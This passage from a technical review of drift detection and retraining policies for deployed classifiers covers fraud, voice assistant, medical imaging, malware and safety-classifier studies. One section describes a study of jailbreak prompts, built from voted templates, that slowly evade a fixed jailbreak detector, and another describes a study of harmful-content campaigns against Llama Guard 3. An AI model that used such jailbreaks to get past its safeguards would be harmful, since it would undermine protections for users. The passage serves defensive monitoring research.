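A score-shift trigger can respond only to changes in the inputs, so it matters how harmful those changes are compared with concept drift. Most of the literature treats covariate shift as the lesser problem. Hinder, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2026), in *Real vs. Virtual Drift*, tested this by separating the two on real data:

1. They split a stream into batches from different periods.
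2. They trained a random forest on each batch to learn how inputs and labels were related in that period.
3. They used the forest from one period to label the inputs from another. New inputs with the old relation give pure covariate shift, and old inputs with the new relation give pure concept drift.

They then trained five types of classifier on 400 examples and tested them on 200 examples with no drift, with covariate shift or with concept drift. They repeated this 500 times for each of five real and five artificial streams and counted how often drift reduced performance.

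On the artificial streams, drift usually reduced performance, and concept drift did more damage than covariate shift. Both effects were much weaker on the real streams, where covariate shift was slightly more likely than concept drift to reduce performance for every type of classifier except the linear support vector machine. This held even though the team had strengthened the concept drift in some real streams by flipping labels. In the streams of card payments and network connections, the natural concept drift was too weak to use, so all the concept drift came from flipped labels.

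This is somewhat encouraging for unlabelled triggers, because the changes they cannot detect may matter less in practice than experiments on artificial streams suggest. But a forest trained on one batch can smooth over a subtle change in the relation, which would make concept drift look milder than it was. The study also counted how often performance fell but did not measure by how much, and it did not test any triggers.

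In a second experiment, Hinder and colleagues added 200 examples from a different period to the 400 training examples. This usually made the classifier worse on artificial streams with concept drift, but on the real streams without flipped labels it helped more often than it hurt. Systems that discard all older data at each alarm may therefore lose useful examples.

### Voice assistant models at Amazon

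Few studies compare alarms from unlabelled scores with performance measured later. Searches of arXiv (for fraud scores with delayed labels and for alarms versus accuracy loss) and PubMed (for medical imaging) found only a handful. Most of those cover only part of the question. The searches did not include content moderation. In medicine, *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) also notes that few recent reports describe monitoring systems in operation.

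The closest match comes from Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. In *Towards Need-Based Spoken Language Understanding Model Updates* (2022), Do, Gaspers and colleagues wanted to avoid retraining every language model at every release. Each model covers one domain, such as music, and extracts the user's intent and details like the song title. They computed 17 signals that compare recent requests with older ones, including changes in the model's average confidence. They then used labelled data from past releases to train a detector that predicts from these signals whether a model's error rate has risen.

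The study reports how reliably the detector picked out models that could stay in place. The table restates those figures in terms of alarms for two model designs, one of which also takes lists of known names as input. For each design, it uses the version with the highest precision.

| | Without name lists | With name lists |
|---|---|---|
| Past releases | 100 | 134 |
| Error rose | 55 | 71 |
| Error rose, and the detector raised an alarm | 47 (85%) | 59 (83%) |
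| Error did not rise, but the detector raised an alarm | 20 of 45 (44%) | 32 of 63 (51%) |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 70% | 65% |

An alarm raised the probability of degradation from 55% to 70% for one design and from 53% to 65% for the other, which is useful evidence but far from proof. The absence of an alarm was more informative, lowering the probability to 24% and 28%, respectively.

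These results count any rise in error as degradation. Under that definition, 45% of the models without name lists had not degraded, and the share was 76% among those the best detector would have left in place. Under the strictest definition the team tried, the improvement was smaller, from 59% to 75%. The table also shows the best of six versions, which was chosen on the same few releases used to measure their quality, so it would probably do a little worse on new releases.

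An algorithm that selected the most useful signals kept between one and four of the 17, and every time these included the change in average confidence when extracting details. This is the best evidence here that a shift in a model's own scores can track degradation. But the detector learned to interpret the shift from more than 200 labelled comparisons, which an operator with a new classifier would not have.

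The team then ran a ten-day live test. One version of the assistant had all its models retrained, and the other had only about half retrained, as the detector recommended. No automatic error measure was significantly worse in the second version, and the GPU cost of training fell by 46.4%.

The saving is clear, but the test doesn't show that the detector chose the right half. Perhaps no model needed retraining that month, or retraining a random half would have worked as well. Do and colleagues say they would have liked to include a version with no models retrained, but left it out to avoid giving customers a worse service. A version with a randomly chosen half would have tested the detector's choices more directly.

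### Fraud scores

*Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams* (Pinto, Sampaio and Bizarro, 2019) describes SAMM, a score-shift trigger built at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection. SAMM compares a histogram of about the last half day of scores with one from roughly the three days before, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical histograms and 1 bit for histograms with no overlap. It raises an alarm when the divergence is unusually high relative to its past values, for example above their 95th percentile. A second model then identifies the transactions and features that best distinguish the recent period, and SAMM lists them in a report.

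The team ran SAMM on five real datasets with more than 22 million online transactions, without adding any artificial drift. They sent 100 of the resulting reports to fraud experts and concluded that the system finds anomalous events the experts consider useful.

However, an alarm can be useful even when the classifier has not degraded. The team wants one even for an attack that the classifier blocks, because a flood of such attempts could overload the system, but a blocked attack is a poor reason to retrain. Expert reviews of alarms also can't reveal periods when the classifier got worse and SAMM raised no alarm. Slow degradation is especially likely to be missed because the three-day reference moves with the stream. With a threshold at the 95th percentile, the divergence will exceed it about 5% of the time even on a stream that never changes.

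Solozobov's card-fraud study allows a small comparison of score shifts with true performance. Besides the planted drift, it covers five consecutive 30-day periods of unaltered real transactions. A simple classifier trained on the month before the first period scored all five. The score shifts in the table are Population Stability Index (PSI) values, calculated from the study's scaled figures.

| Period | Score shift (PSI) | F1 | Share of fraud |
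|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.073 | 0.178 | 4.0% |
| 2 | 0.122 | 0.182 | 4.0% |
| 3 | 0.086 | 0.152 | 4.0% |
| 4 | 0.087 | 0.165 | 3.4% |
| 5 | 0.115 | 0.142 | 3.4% |

The largest shift came in the period with the best F1, and the second largest in the period with the worst. The correlation between shift and F1 is close to zero, at about −0.1, though five periods are far too few to show whether the two are related. F1 fell by a fifth between the first and last periods, but a trigger with the usual PSI threshold of 0.2 would never have fired. Because the classifier was very weak from the start and F1 partly depends on the share of fraud, this is only weak evidence of how a good fraud model would behave.

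To create covariate shift, Solozobov added increasing noise to three features. In the first period, the combined monitor detected the shift almost entirely through its test on the inputs. The score PSI barely moved, from 0.073 to 0.078, and F1 did not fall. In the fifth period, the noise raised the score PSI from 0.115 to about 0.35 and reduced F1 from 0.142 to 0.123. The scores tracked the drop in F1 better than the inputs did, at least for this kind of change.

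### Chest X-rays

The arrival of COVID-19 gave researchers a natural drift with a known date. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, together with a classifier that looks for 14 conditions. A test that combined features of the images with the classifier's outputs detected the first wave after a delay. Meanwhile the classifier's average AUROC hardly changed. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.)

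Kore and colleagues conclude that performance is a poor proxy for drift. To someone deciding whether to retrain, the same result looks like an alarm set off by a harmless shift. The shift may still have done some harm, because AUROC does not measure calibration or the effect of decision thresholds, and an average over 14 conditions can hide a loss on one. In their simulated shifts, the F1 for individual conditions changed more than the averages did.

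Sample size severely limited what the test could detect. When the team simulated a growing share of male patients, the shift never came close to statistical significance with 500 images. With 4,000, it reached significance only after a 40% increase in that share. A small clinic might take months to produce 4,000 X-rays.

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) used artificial changes to measure how closely score shifts follow harm. They altered real chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them, and ran two classifiers on each version. A monitor on the classifiers' internal representation of the images fired in 97% of the 60 cases, and one on the outputs fired in 52%. In six further tests, they changed the internal representation without changing any output. The representation monitor fired every time and the output monitor never did,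 so monitoring outputs avoids at least one kind of irrelevant alarm.

How closely score shifts tracked harm depended heavily on the measure of harm. Shifts in the mean probability explained 97% of the variance in the Brier score, the mean squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, but only 40% of the variance in AUROC loss. When the team used these shifts to predict the harm from unfamiliar kinds of alteration, the error for the Brier score was less than half that of guessing the average harm. For AUROC and F1 losses, the error was 1.6 and 1.7 times that of guessing. Part of the close match with the Brier score arises because both quantities are calculated from the same probabilities. Calibration improved in 22 of the 60 cases, so the direction of the effect was also uncertain.

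### A jailbreak detector over nine months

Jailbreaks are prompts that trick a language model into answering requests it should refuse. For *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 of them and 19,650 harmless prompts, covering ten months of 2023. They trained a detector on the first month's data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

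The prompts are real, but the team reconstructed much of their timing. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from only 76 templates on a website where users voted for the ones that worked. The team drew ten templates a day, favouring those with many votes or fast-growing vote counts, and combined them with harmful requests. Real attackers may have switched tactics faster or slower than the votes suggest.

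The study did not test a score-shift trigger. It shows the detector's confidence in jailbreaks declining, but the curve plots the lowest score among each day's known jailbreaks, and an operator without labels would not know which prompts were jailbreaks.

A rough calculation suggests that ADWIN would not have detected this degradation. Jailbreaks make up about 17% of the dataset. If the extra 5.3% of them that the detector missed went from a score near 1 to a score near 0, the mean score fell by less than 0.01. With δ = 0.002 and the variance form of the cut, ADWIN would need roughly 140,000 prompts on each side of the change to detect that, and the whole dataset has 23,550. Jailbreaks would probably be much rarer on a real service, making the change in the mean even smaller. The team assumes that the correct label for a given prompt never changes, so the degradation was detectable in principle,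 but it affected too small a share of the traffic.

Unlabelled scores were still useful for routine retraining. Piet and colleagues retrained the detector every week on its own predictions, without waiting for an alarm. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the frozen version. Retraining on human labels for every prompt did no better. Self-training worked because the attacks changed slowly and the detector started with a full month of labelled data. With only one week of labelled data and monthly retraining, it caught 95.6% at a false-positive rate of 0.3%, practically the same as without retraining.

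Self-training also did not prepare the detector for unfamiliar attacks. It caught only 9% of one kind of automatically generated jailbreak that does not appear in the dataset, and 12% of another.

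## Triggers compared with schedules and small labelled samples

Weekly retraining of the jailbreak detector worked without any alarm, so an operator may not need a trigger at all. They could spend the same labels and retraining runs in at least four ways:

| Policy | When the operator buys labels | When the system updates the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled trigger | After an alarm on scores or inputs | After an alarm |
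| Fixed schedule | Before each scheduled update | Every week, or every so many inputs |
| Labelled-error trigger | All the time, to monitor errors | When errors rise |
| Regular labelled sample | A small random batch each period | When estimated performance falls below a set floor |

A fair comparison gives each policy the same total number of labels, including those used for monitoring and for checking candidates. It also uses the same classifier, the same rule for choosing which examples to label, the same amount of training data per update and the same delay before an update takes effect. Few studies meet all these conditions. For example, PACT's periodic baseline used a different rule from PACT for choosing which examples to label.

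### Equal budgets for retraining

Dasari compared three policies in 3,933 simulated runs: retraining periodically, retraining when the recent error rate passes a threshold, and retraining when ADWIN detects a change in the errors. Each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times per stream, and the old classifier stayed in service until its replacement was ready. Both error-based policies use the true label of every input, so the study doesn't test a score-shift trigger.

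The artificial streams had 10,000 inputs, with drift starting halfway through. The table shows accuracy after that point for a linear classifier that changed only when it was retrained.

| Policy | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN on labelled errors | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrained | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

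Periodic retraining clearly outperformed the reactive policies on abrupt and gradual drift. The reactive policies did better when the labelling rule switched back and forth every 1,000 inputs, but the difference was not statistically significant. On LUFlow, a set of real network traffic, periodic retraining reached 88.4% after abrupt drift and ADWIN reached 61.8%, though this comparison used only three versions of the stream.

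The settings probably explain much of the reactive policies' failure. The error-threshold policy fired when more than 27% of the last 200 predictions were wrong, and the normal error rate was 23.8%. With 200 predictions, the standard error of that rate is about 3 percentage points, so the threshold was about one standard error above normal. A stable classifier would exceed it about one time in seven. With short retraining delays, this policy used its whole budget before the drift began. Longer delays raised its accuracy under abrupt drift from 49.3% to 71.7%, because the system blocked new retraining runs while one was in progress, which left some of the budget for later.

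ADWIN had the opposite problem. Dasari lists a window size of 500 for it. If that was a cap, two halves of 250 inputs would have to differ by about 23.5 percentage points for ADWIN to detect a change, using the Hoeffding form of its cut. In the gradual streams, the frozen classifier's error rose by about 26 points over 1,000 inputs, so the halves would differ by only about 6.5 points. Without a cap, the difference could have kept growing as the window lengthened.

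The policies also had equal retraining budgets, but under gradual drift ADWIN used only 30% of its runs, so part of the periodic policy's lead comes from retraining more often. A schedule limited to the number of runs ADWIN used would have tested timing more fairly. Counting labels would favour the schedule, since it needs them only for training.

Schedules can also waste part of their update budget. With 20 runs planned at intervals of 500 inputs and a delay of 520, each run that started was still in progress when the next was due, so the system skipped every other one and made only about ten updates. An operator can avoid this by keeping the interval longer than the delay.

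### Whether an update is worth its cost

In half of the study's design, the classifier also learned from every labelled input as it arrived. ADWIN then averaged 1.1 retraining runs per stream under abrupt drift and 0.96 under gradual drift. The labelling rule had changed as much as before, but the classifier adapted so quickly that its errors hardly rose. The missing alarms did not reduce accuracy, which after the drift was 77.2% with ADWIN, 77.1% with periodic retraining and 77.4% with no retraining.

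Dasari concludes that whether the error distribution has changed and whether retraining is worth its cost are separate questions. The results seem to support this. Retraining was useless when the classifier learned continuously, even though the data had changed. When the classifier was frozen and drift was gradual, retraining would have helped a lot, but ADWIN often could not detect a change.

The second question needs an estimate of the benefit:

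net benefit = (errors avoided per input × inputs until the next update × cost of an error) − cost of labels and retraining.

Suppose an update uses fifty labels and removes a tenth of the false positives, and that dismissing a false positive takes as long as providing a label. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a centre with a million events a day saves 100 dismissals daily and makes up the labelling time in half a day. A centre with 10,000 events a day saves one dismissal daily and takes fifty days to make up the time, by which point the data may have changed again. The same alarm could therefore justify an update at the larger centre but not at the smaller one.

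In a card-fraud dataset that Dasari rejected for the main experiment, 190 of 428 features had shifted between the earlier and later halves at p < 0.001, yet the classifier's performance did not consistently fall. A trigger on those features would have raised alarms over harmless shifts. Labels did not solve the problem either, because fraud was so rare that the errors were erratic. ADWIN used its whole budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial configurations.

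These results come from a linear classifier that received labels immediately. Late labels would delay the reactive policies and leave a continuously learning classifier out of date for longer.

Brom and Li (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested a more elaborate way to decide when to retrain. They studied models that choose among options written by the caller and return a probability for each. Software can accept the answers above a confidence threshold, with a guarantee that, for instance, 95% of them are correct. The results did not support the preregistered claim that their Bayesian retraining loop would beat the best competing policy on cost in three kinds of drift.

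The loop avoided needless retraining when a change had not degraded the model, but recalibrating the probabilities cost about the same. When the model had degraded, rechecking the threshold in every window met the promised accuracy more often. That comparison was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the failed prediction. Still, both results suggest trying cheaper repairs before retraining.

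### Malware classifiers

*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) reports 400 experiments on Android malware, covering 20 pairings of five malware families, four types of classifier and five policies. The policies were never retraining, retraining on every batch, and retraining when a detector fired, with three detectors tested separately. The detectors monitored the apps' features, such as permissions and system calls, and used neither scores nor labels. The best detector, a one-class SVM, draws a boundary around one batch and raises an alarm when the ratio of outliers to inliers changes enough in a later batch.

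These are the average results for one of the classifiers, a neural network:

| Policy | Accuracy | Retraining runs saved |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 82.5% | all |
| One-class SVM | 94.9% | about 65% |
| Clustering | 94.8% | about 58% |
| MMD | 93.8% | about 69% |
| Every batch | 96.7% | none |

The one-class SVM saved two thirds of the retraining runs and lost two points of accuracy, but the study doesn't show that the detectors chose good moments to retrain. It didn't test a schedule that retrains on every third batch, which would save about as many runs. The team also chose each detector's settings by the resulting accuracy. They tried 540 settings for the one-class SVM, 240 for clustering and 100 for MMD, so the detector that did best also had the most chances to get a good result.

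Although the detectors needed no labels, the experiment used labelled data, with each batch containing 50 apps from one known family. The classifier had to distinguish that family from another, rather than malware from harmless apps. The team also tuned every classifier on the test data from its own batch. This favours frequent retraining, because each new classifier is tuned to the data used to score it. The team acknowledges the tuning and treats the results as an upper bound, but wrongly argues that it affects all policies alike.

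An earlier study, *Efficient Concept Drift Handling for Batch Android Malware Detection Models* (Molina-Coronado, Mori and colleagues, 2023), monitored performance directly. It trained three existing malware detectors on apps from 2012 and tested them on 28 quarters from 2013 to 2019. It applied a Page–Hinkley test to the average of recall and the share of harmless apps correctly passed. This requires a label for every app, which the team derived from antivirus programs' verdicts.

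The trigger led to seven or eight retraining runs per detector, compared with 28 on the quarterly schedule. This reduced computation but not the number of labels needed for monitoring, and it lowered performance by only 2.3% on average.

The trigger may also have fired mostly by chance. Each quarter had 30 malicious and 300 harmless apps. If recall is 80%, the monitored average has a standard error of almost 4 percentage points, but the test fired when the accumulated shortfall exceeded 2 points. By a rough calculation, a detector whose true performance never changed would set off about seven alarms in 28 quarters. Retraining at arbitrary times might therefore have worked nearly as well.

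In the same study, choosing which apps to label saved far more labels than choosing when to retrain. With quarterly retraining on all labels, the three detectors averaged 0.80 on the performance measure. When a selection method called HICL chose 15% of the new apps for labelling, or about fifty a quarter, the average was 0.78. HICL favours apps that look unlike the training data or that the detector classifies with low confidence.

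### What a small random sample can measure

A regular labelled sample estimates performance directly, so it can reveal concept drift that leaves every score unchanged. Its precision depends on the number of labels. If n randomly chosen inputs are labelled and the true accuracy is a, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n).

With 200 labels and an accuracy of 90%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.09/200), or 4.2 percentage points. Halving the margin requires four times as many labels.

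Suppose an operator labels a random sample of 200 inputs each week and investigates whenever fewer than 172 predictions are correct. If accuracy stays at 90%, this happens in about 3% of weeks, or once or twice a year. The check catches a fall to 80% in about 98% of weeks, but a fall to 87% in only about 30%. Because the sample is random, these rates are easy to calculate whatever the shape of the score distribution. Bursts don't matter much if the operator draws the sample from the whole week's inputs.

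Estimating recall for a rare class takes far more labels because only the positive inputs count. If 1% of alerts are attacks, 200 random alerts contain two on average, and 13% of such samples contain none. Estimating a recall of 90% to within 4.2 points requires 200 attacks, and finding that many means labelling about 20,000 random alerts. At 10 to 20 minutes per alert, the labelling would take 3,300 to 6,700 hours.

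Knowing the outcome of every flagged alert hardly reduces this number. If recall is 90% and missed attacks are 0.1% of all alerts, 20,000 labels from below the threshold would contain about 20 missed attacks. The uncertainty in that count alone means recall could be between about 86% and 94%. An operator can improve the estimate by sampling more heavily where missed attacks are likely and weighting the results to compensate, but this fails if missed attacks score as low as benign alerts.

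Small samples are also unreliable for choosing between two classifiers. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of adapting an image classifier, each of which worked better on some kinds of image corruption. Picking the one with fewer errors on 75 randomly chosen labelled images was wrong 24% to 39% of the time. A system that accepts or rejects an update using fifty labels risks the same mistake.

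The PORTAL controller requests labels only where the candidate classifiers disagree, and stops when the remaining labels can't change the choice. It also reuses earlier labels, which is risky if conditions change. In one simulation, the correct labels changed while the classifiers' predictions stayed the same. A version that gave all past labels full weight requested no new ones, and its accuracy fell from 72% to 23%. Gradually discounting old labels brought accuracy back to 68%. The PORTAL team therefore recommends reserving some labels for periodic checks, even when the choice seems certain.

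An operator who wants a guarantee should also act on a lower confidence bound for accuracy rather than on the estimate. When Brom and Li chose confidence thresholds from estimated accuracy alone, the accuracy guarantee failed in 147 of 190 evaluations. It held in all 190 with a method that checks each threshold against a statistical bound. Such bounds need a minimum number of labels. To claim at least 95% accuracy with 95% confidence, an operator needs 59 correct predictions in a row, because a classifier with 95% accuracy would achieve that only 4.8% of the time.

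### Combining a few labels with model-made labels

If labels are scarce, a second model can label the remaining inputs, and the real labels can correct its bias. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, turned this idea into a monitor called PPRM. It estimates the deployed classifier's error rate as

ηU + (T − ηM),

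where U is the error rate on the unlabelled inputs according to the model-made labels. T is the error rate on the labelled inputs according to the true labels, and M is the error rate on those same inputs according to the model-made labels. The weight η controls how much the estimate relies on the second model.

For example, with η = 1, suppose the second model estimates an error rate of 6% on the unlabelled inputs and 7% on the labelled ones, but the error rate measured from the true labels is 12%. The second model therefore underestimates the error rate by 5 points on the labelled inputs, and adding those 5 points to the 6% gives a corrected estimate of 11%. The corrected estimate is right on average even if the second model is bad. A good second model makes it less noisy, because most of the information then comes from the large unlabelled sample.

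PPRM averages these estimates from the start of deployment and computes a lower bound, valid at every step, on the average error rate. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the original error rate plus a tolerance. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level the operator sets. This guarantee requires independent inputs and at least one label at every step, with the labelled and unlabelled inputs drawn from the same distribution. Labelling only high-scoring alerts would break the last condition. Unlike an estimate from calibrated scores, the guarantee doesn't require the classifier to stay calibrated.

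In the main experiments, each step brought one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs, and the permitted false-alarm probability was 25%, which is high.

| Task | Error passes the limit | PPRM alarm | Alarm from the labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with increasing noise | step 600 | about 760 | about 800 |
| Questions to a language model | step 280 | about 500 | about 530 |

The model-made labels brought the alarm forward by 30 to 40 steps, a modest but useful gain. A stronger second model helped more. When GPT-4.1 supplied the labels for the language-model task, the alarm came at step 450. In the image experiment, a monitor without any true labels never fired, so even one true label per step made a large difference.

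PPRM reacts slowly to a late change because it monitors the average error rate since deployment. If the error rate is 10% for 10,000 steps and then jumps to 30%, the average takes about 3,300 more steps to rise by 5 percentage points, even if every error is observed. Monthly restarts would help, but they would have to share one false-alarm allowance.

### A second classifier trained on a few labels

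CDSeer, which Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Retrain?*, developed with the telecoms company Ericsson, uses its labels to train an "inspector" model:

1. The system groups the latest 1,000 inputs into clusters, and an expert labels one input from each, up to about ten in total.
2. It keeps the latest 15 labels and spreads them to nearby unlabelled inputs.
3. It trains the inspector on the result.
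4. It compares the inspector's predictions with the deployed classifier's, and a Page–Hinkley test raises an alarm when they disagree more often than before.

Because the inspector is trained on new labels, CDSeer can detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. The method assumes that inputs in the same cluster usually have the same label. That may be true for network congestion. But a few attacks hidden among thousands of similar harmless alerts would rarely be chosen for labelling, and the system would label them as harmless.

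Three of the test datasets each had two known concept drifts and no change in the inputs. Precision is the share of alarms that matched a known drift, and recall is the share of known drifts found. The comparison was a Page–Hinkley test with access to every label.

| Dataset | CDSeer: precision | CDSeer: recall | All labels: precision | All labels: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ericsson routers | 71% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
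| SEA | 62% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Sine | 48% | 80% | 100% | 50% |

CDSeer found most of the drifts using labels for only 0.6% of these inputs, which is impressive, though six drifts is a small sample. Its main weakness is false alarms. ECHO, an earlier method that also uses some labels, needed 48% of the router labels and had a precision of 14%.

The 0.6%, about 270 labels on the router data, appears to leave out the labels for retraining the deployed classifier. The precision and recall figures imply about three alarms per run. If each alarm led to retraining on the latest 1,000 labelled inputs, as in the fully labelled comparison, the updates would have needed about ten times as many labels as the monitoring. The router classifier's accuracy was only slightly higher with CDSeer (96.8%) than without any updates (96.6%).

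### Estimating whether each verdict is correct

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, monitor safety classifiers for language models during deployment without labels. Their method, RCV, uses the classifier's internal activations to estimate the probability that each verdict is wrong under the operator's policy. It has separate small logistic models for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts because a wrong "safe" verdict misses something harmful, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless.

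Training these models takes thousands of labels, which a language model produced by applying the written policy. Once the models are trained, RCV reverses verdicts that are probably wrong, and a CUSUM test raises an alarm when low correctness estimates become more common. Averaging the estimates gives the current error rate only if they are still calibrated, a condition that also limits accuracy estimates from scores. The operator also needs access to the classifier's internals.

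Across three classifiers and two datasets, RCV caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had passed. A version that used only the classifier's score caught fewer in every case, by 10 to 48 percentage points. The classifiers give many of the items they miss confidently safe scores, so the activations contain information about errors that is missing from the score.

For monitoring, however, the advantage over scores was small. Sandoval and Topcu added one new category of harmful content at a time to the traffic of one classifier, Llama Guard 3, and raised that category's share from 0% to 30% over 19,000 items. They compared RCV with a KS test on the scores.

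| Monitor | Campaigns detected | Median attack share at the alarm | False alarms on streams without drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCV | 100 of 100 | 11.5% | 14 of 90 |
| KS test on scores | 100 of 100 | 13.4% | 0 of 90 |

RCV fired about 1,200 items earlier than the KS test but raised many more false alarms. The team had set the same 30% false-alarm allowance for both monitors, but the KS test stayed far below it and might have fired as early as RCV with a lower threshold. This is one of the better results for a score-shift trigger, although the attacks grew to a much larger share of traffic than most services would see.

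After each alarm in a separate set of 100 episodes, the system collected labels, refitted the two small models and tested the result on 300 held-out labels. It accepted an update in 79 episodes and used a median of 600 labels per episode. Recall improved in 44 of those 79, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8. All 100 episodes contained a real change, but this repair measurably improved recall in fewer than half of them.

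The 300-label check was itself unreliable because it contained few unsafe items and its recall estimates had a standard error of 3 to 7 points. In one episode, the system failed the check, so the team fine-tuned the classifier. On a larger set of 2,820 items, the system met the standard even without fine-tuning, so the repair may have been unnecessary.

The team also ran five chains of successive campaigns, adding each repaired category to the monitor's reference data before the next campaign began. Two chains ended when a new campaign raised no alarm. Nobody then labelled the traffic, so, as Sandoval and Topcu point out, they could not confirm that the campaign was harmless. A regular random sample would have helped, because 200 random labels would have included about 60 items from the new category if it reached the planned maximum of 30%.
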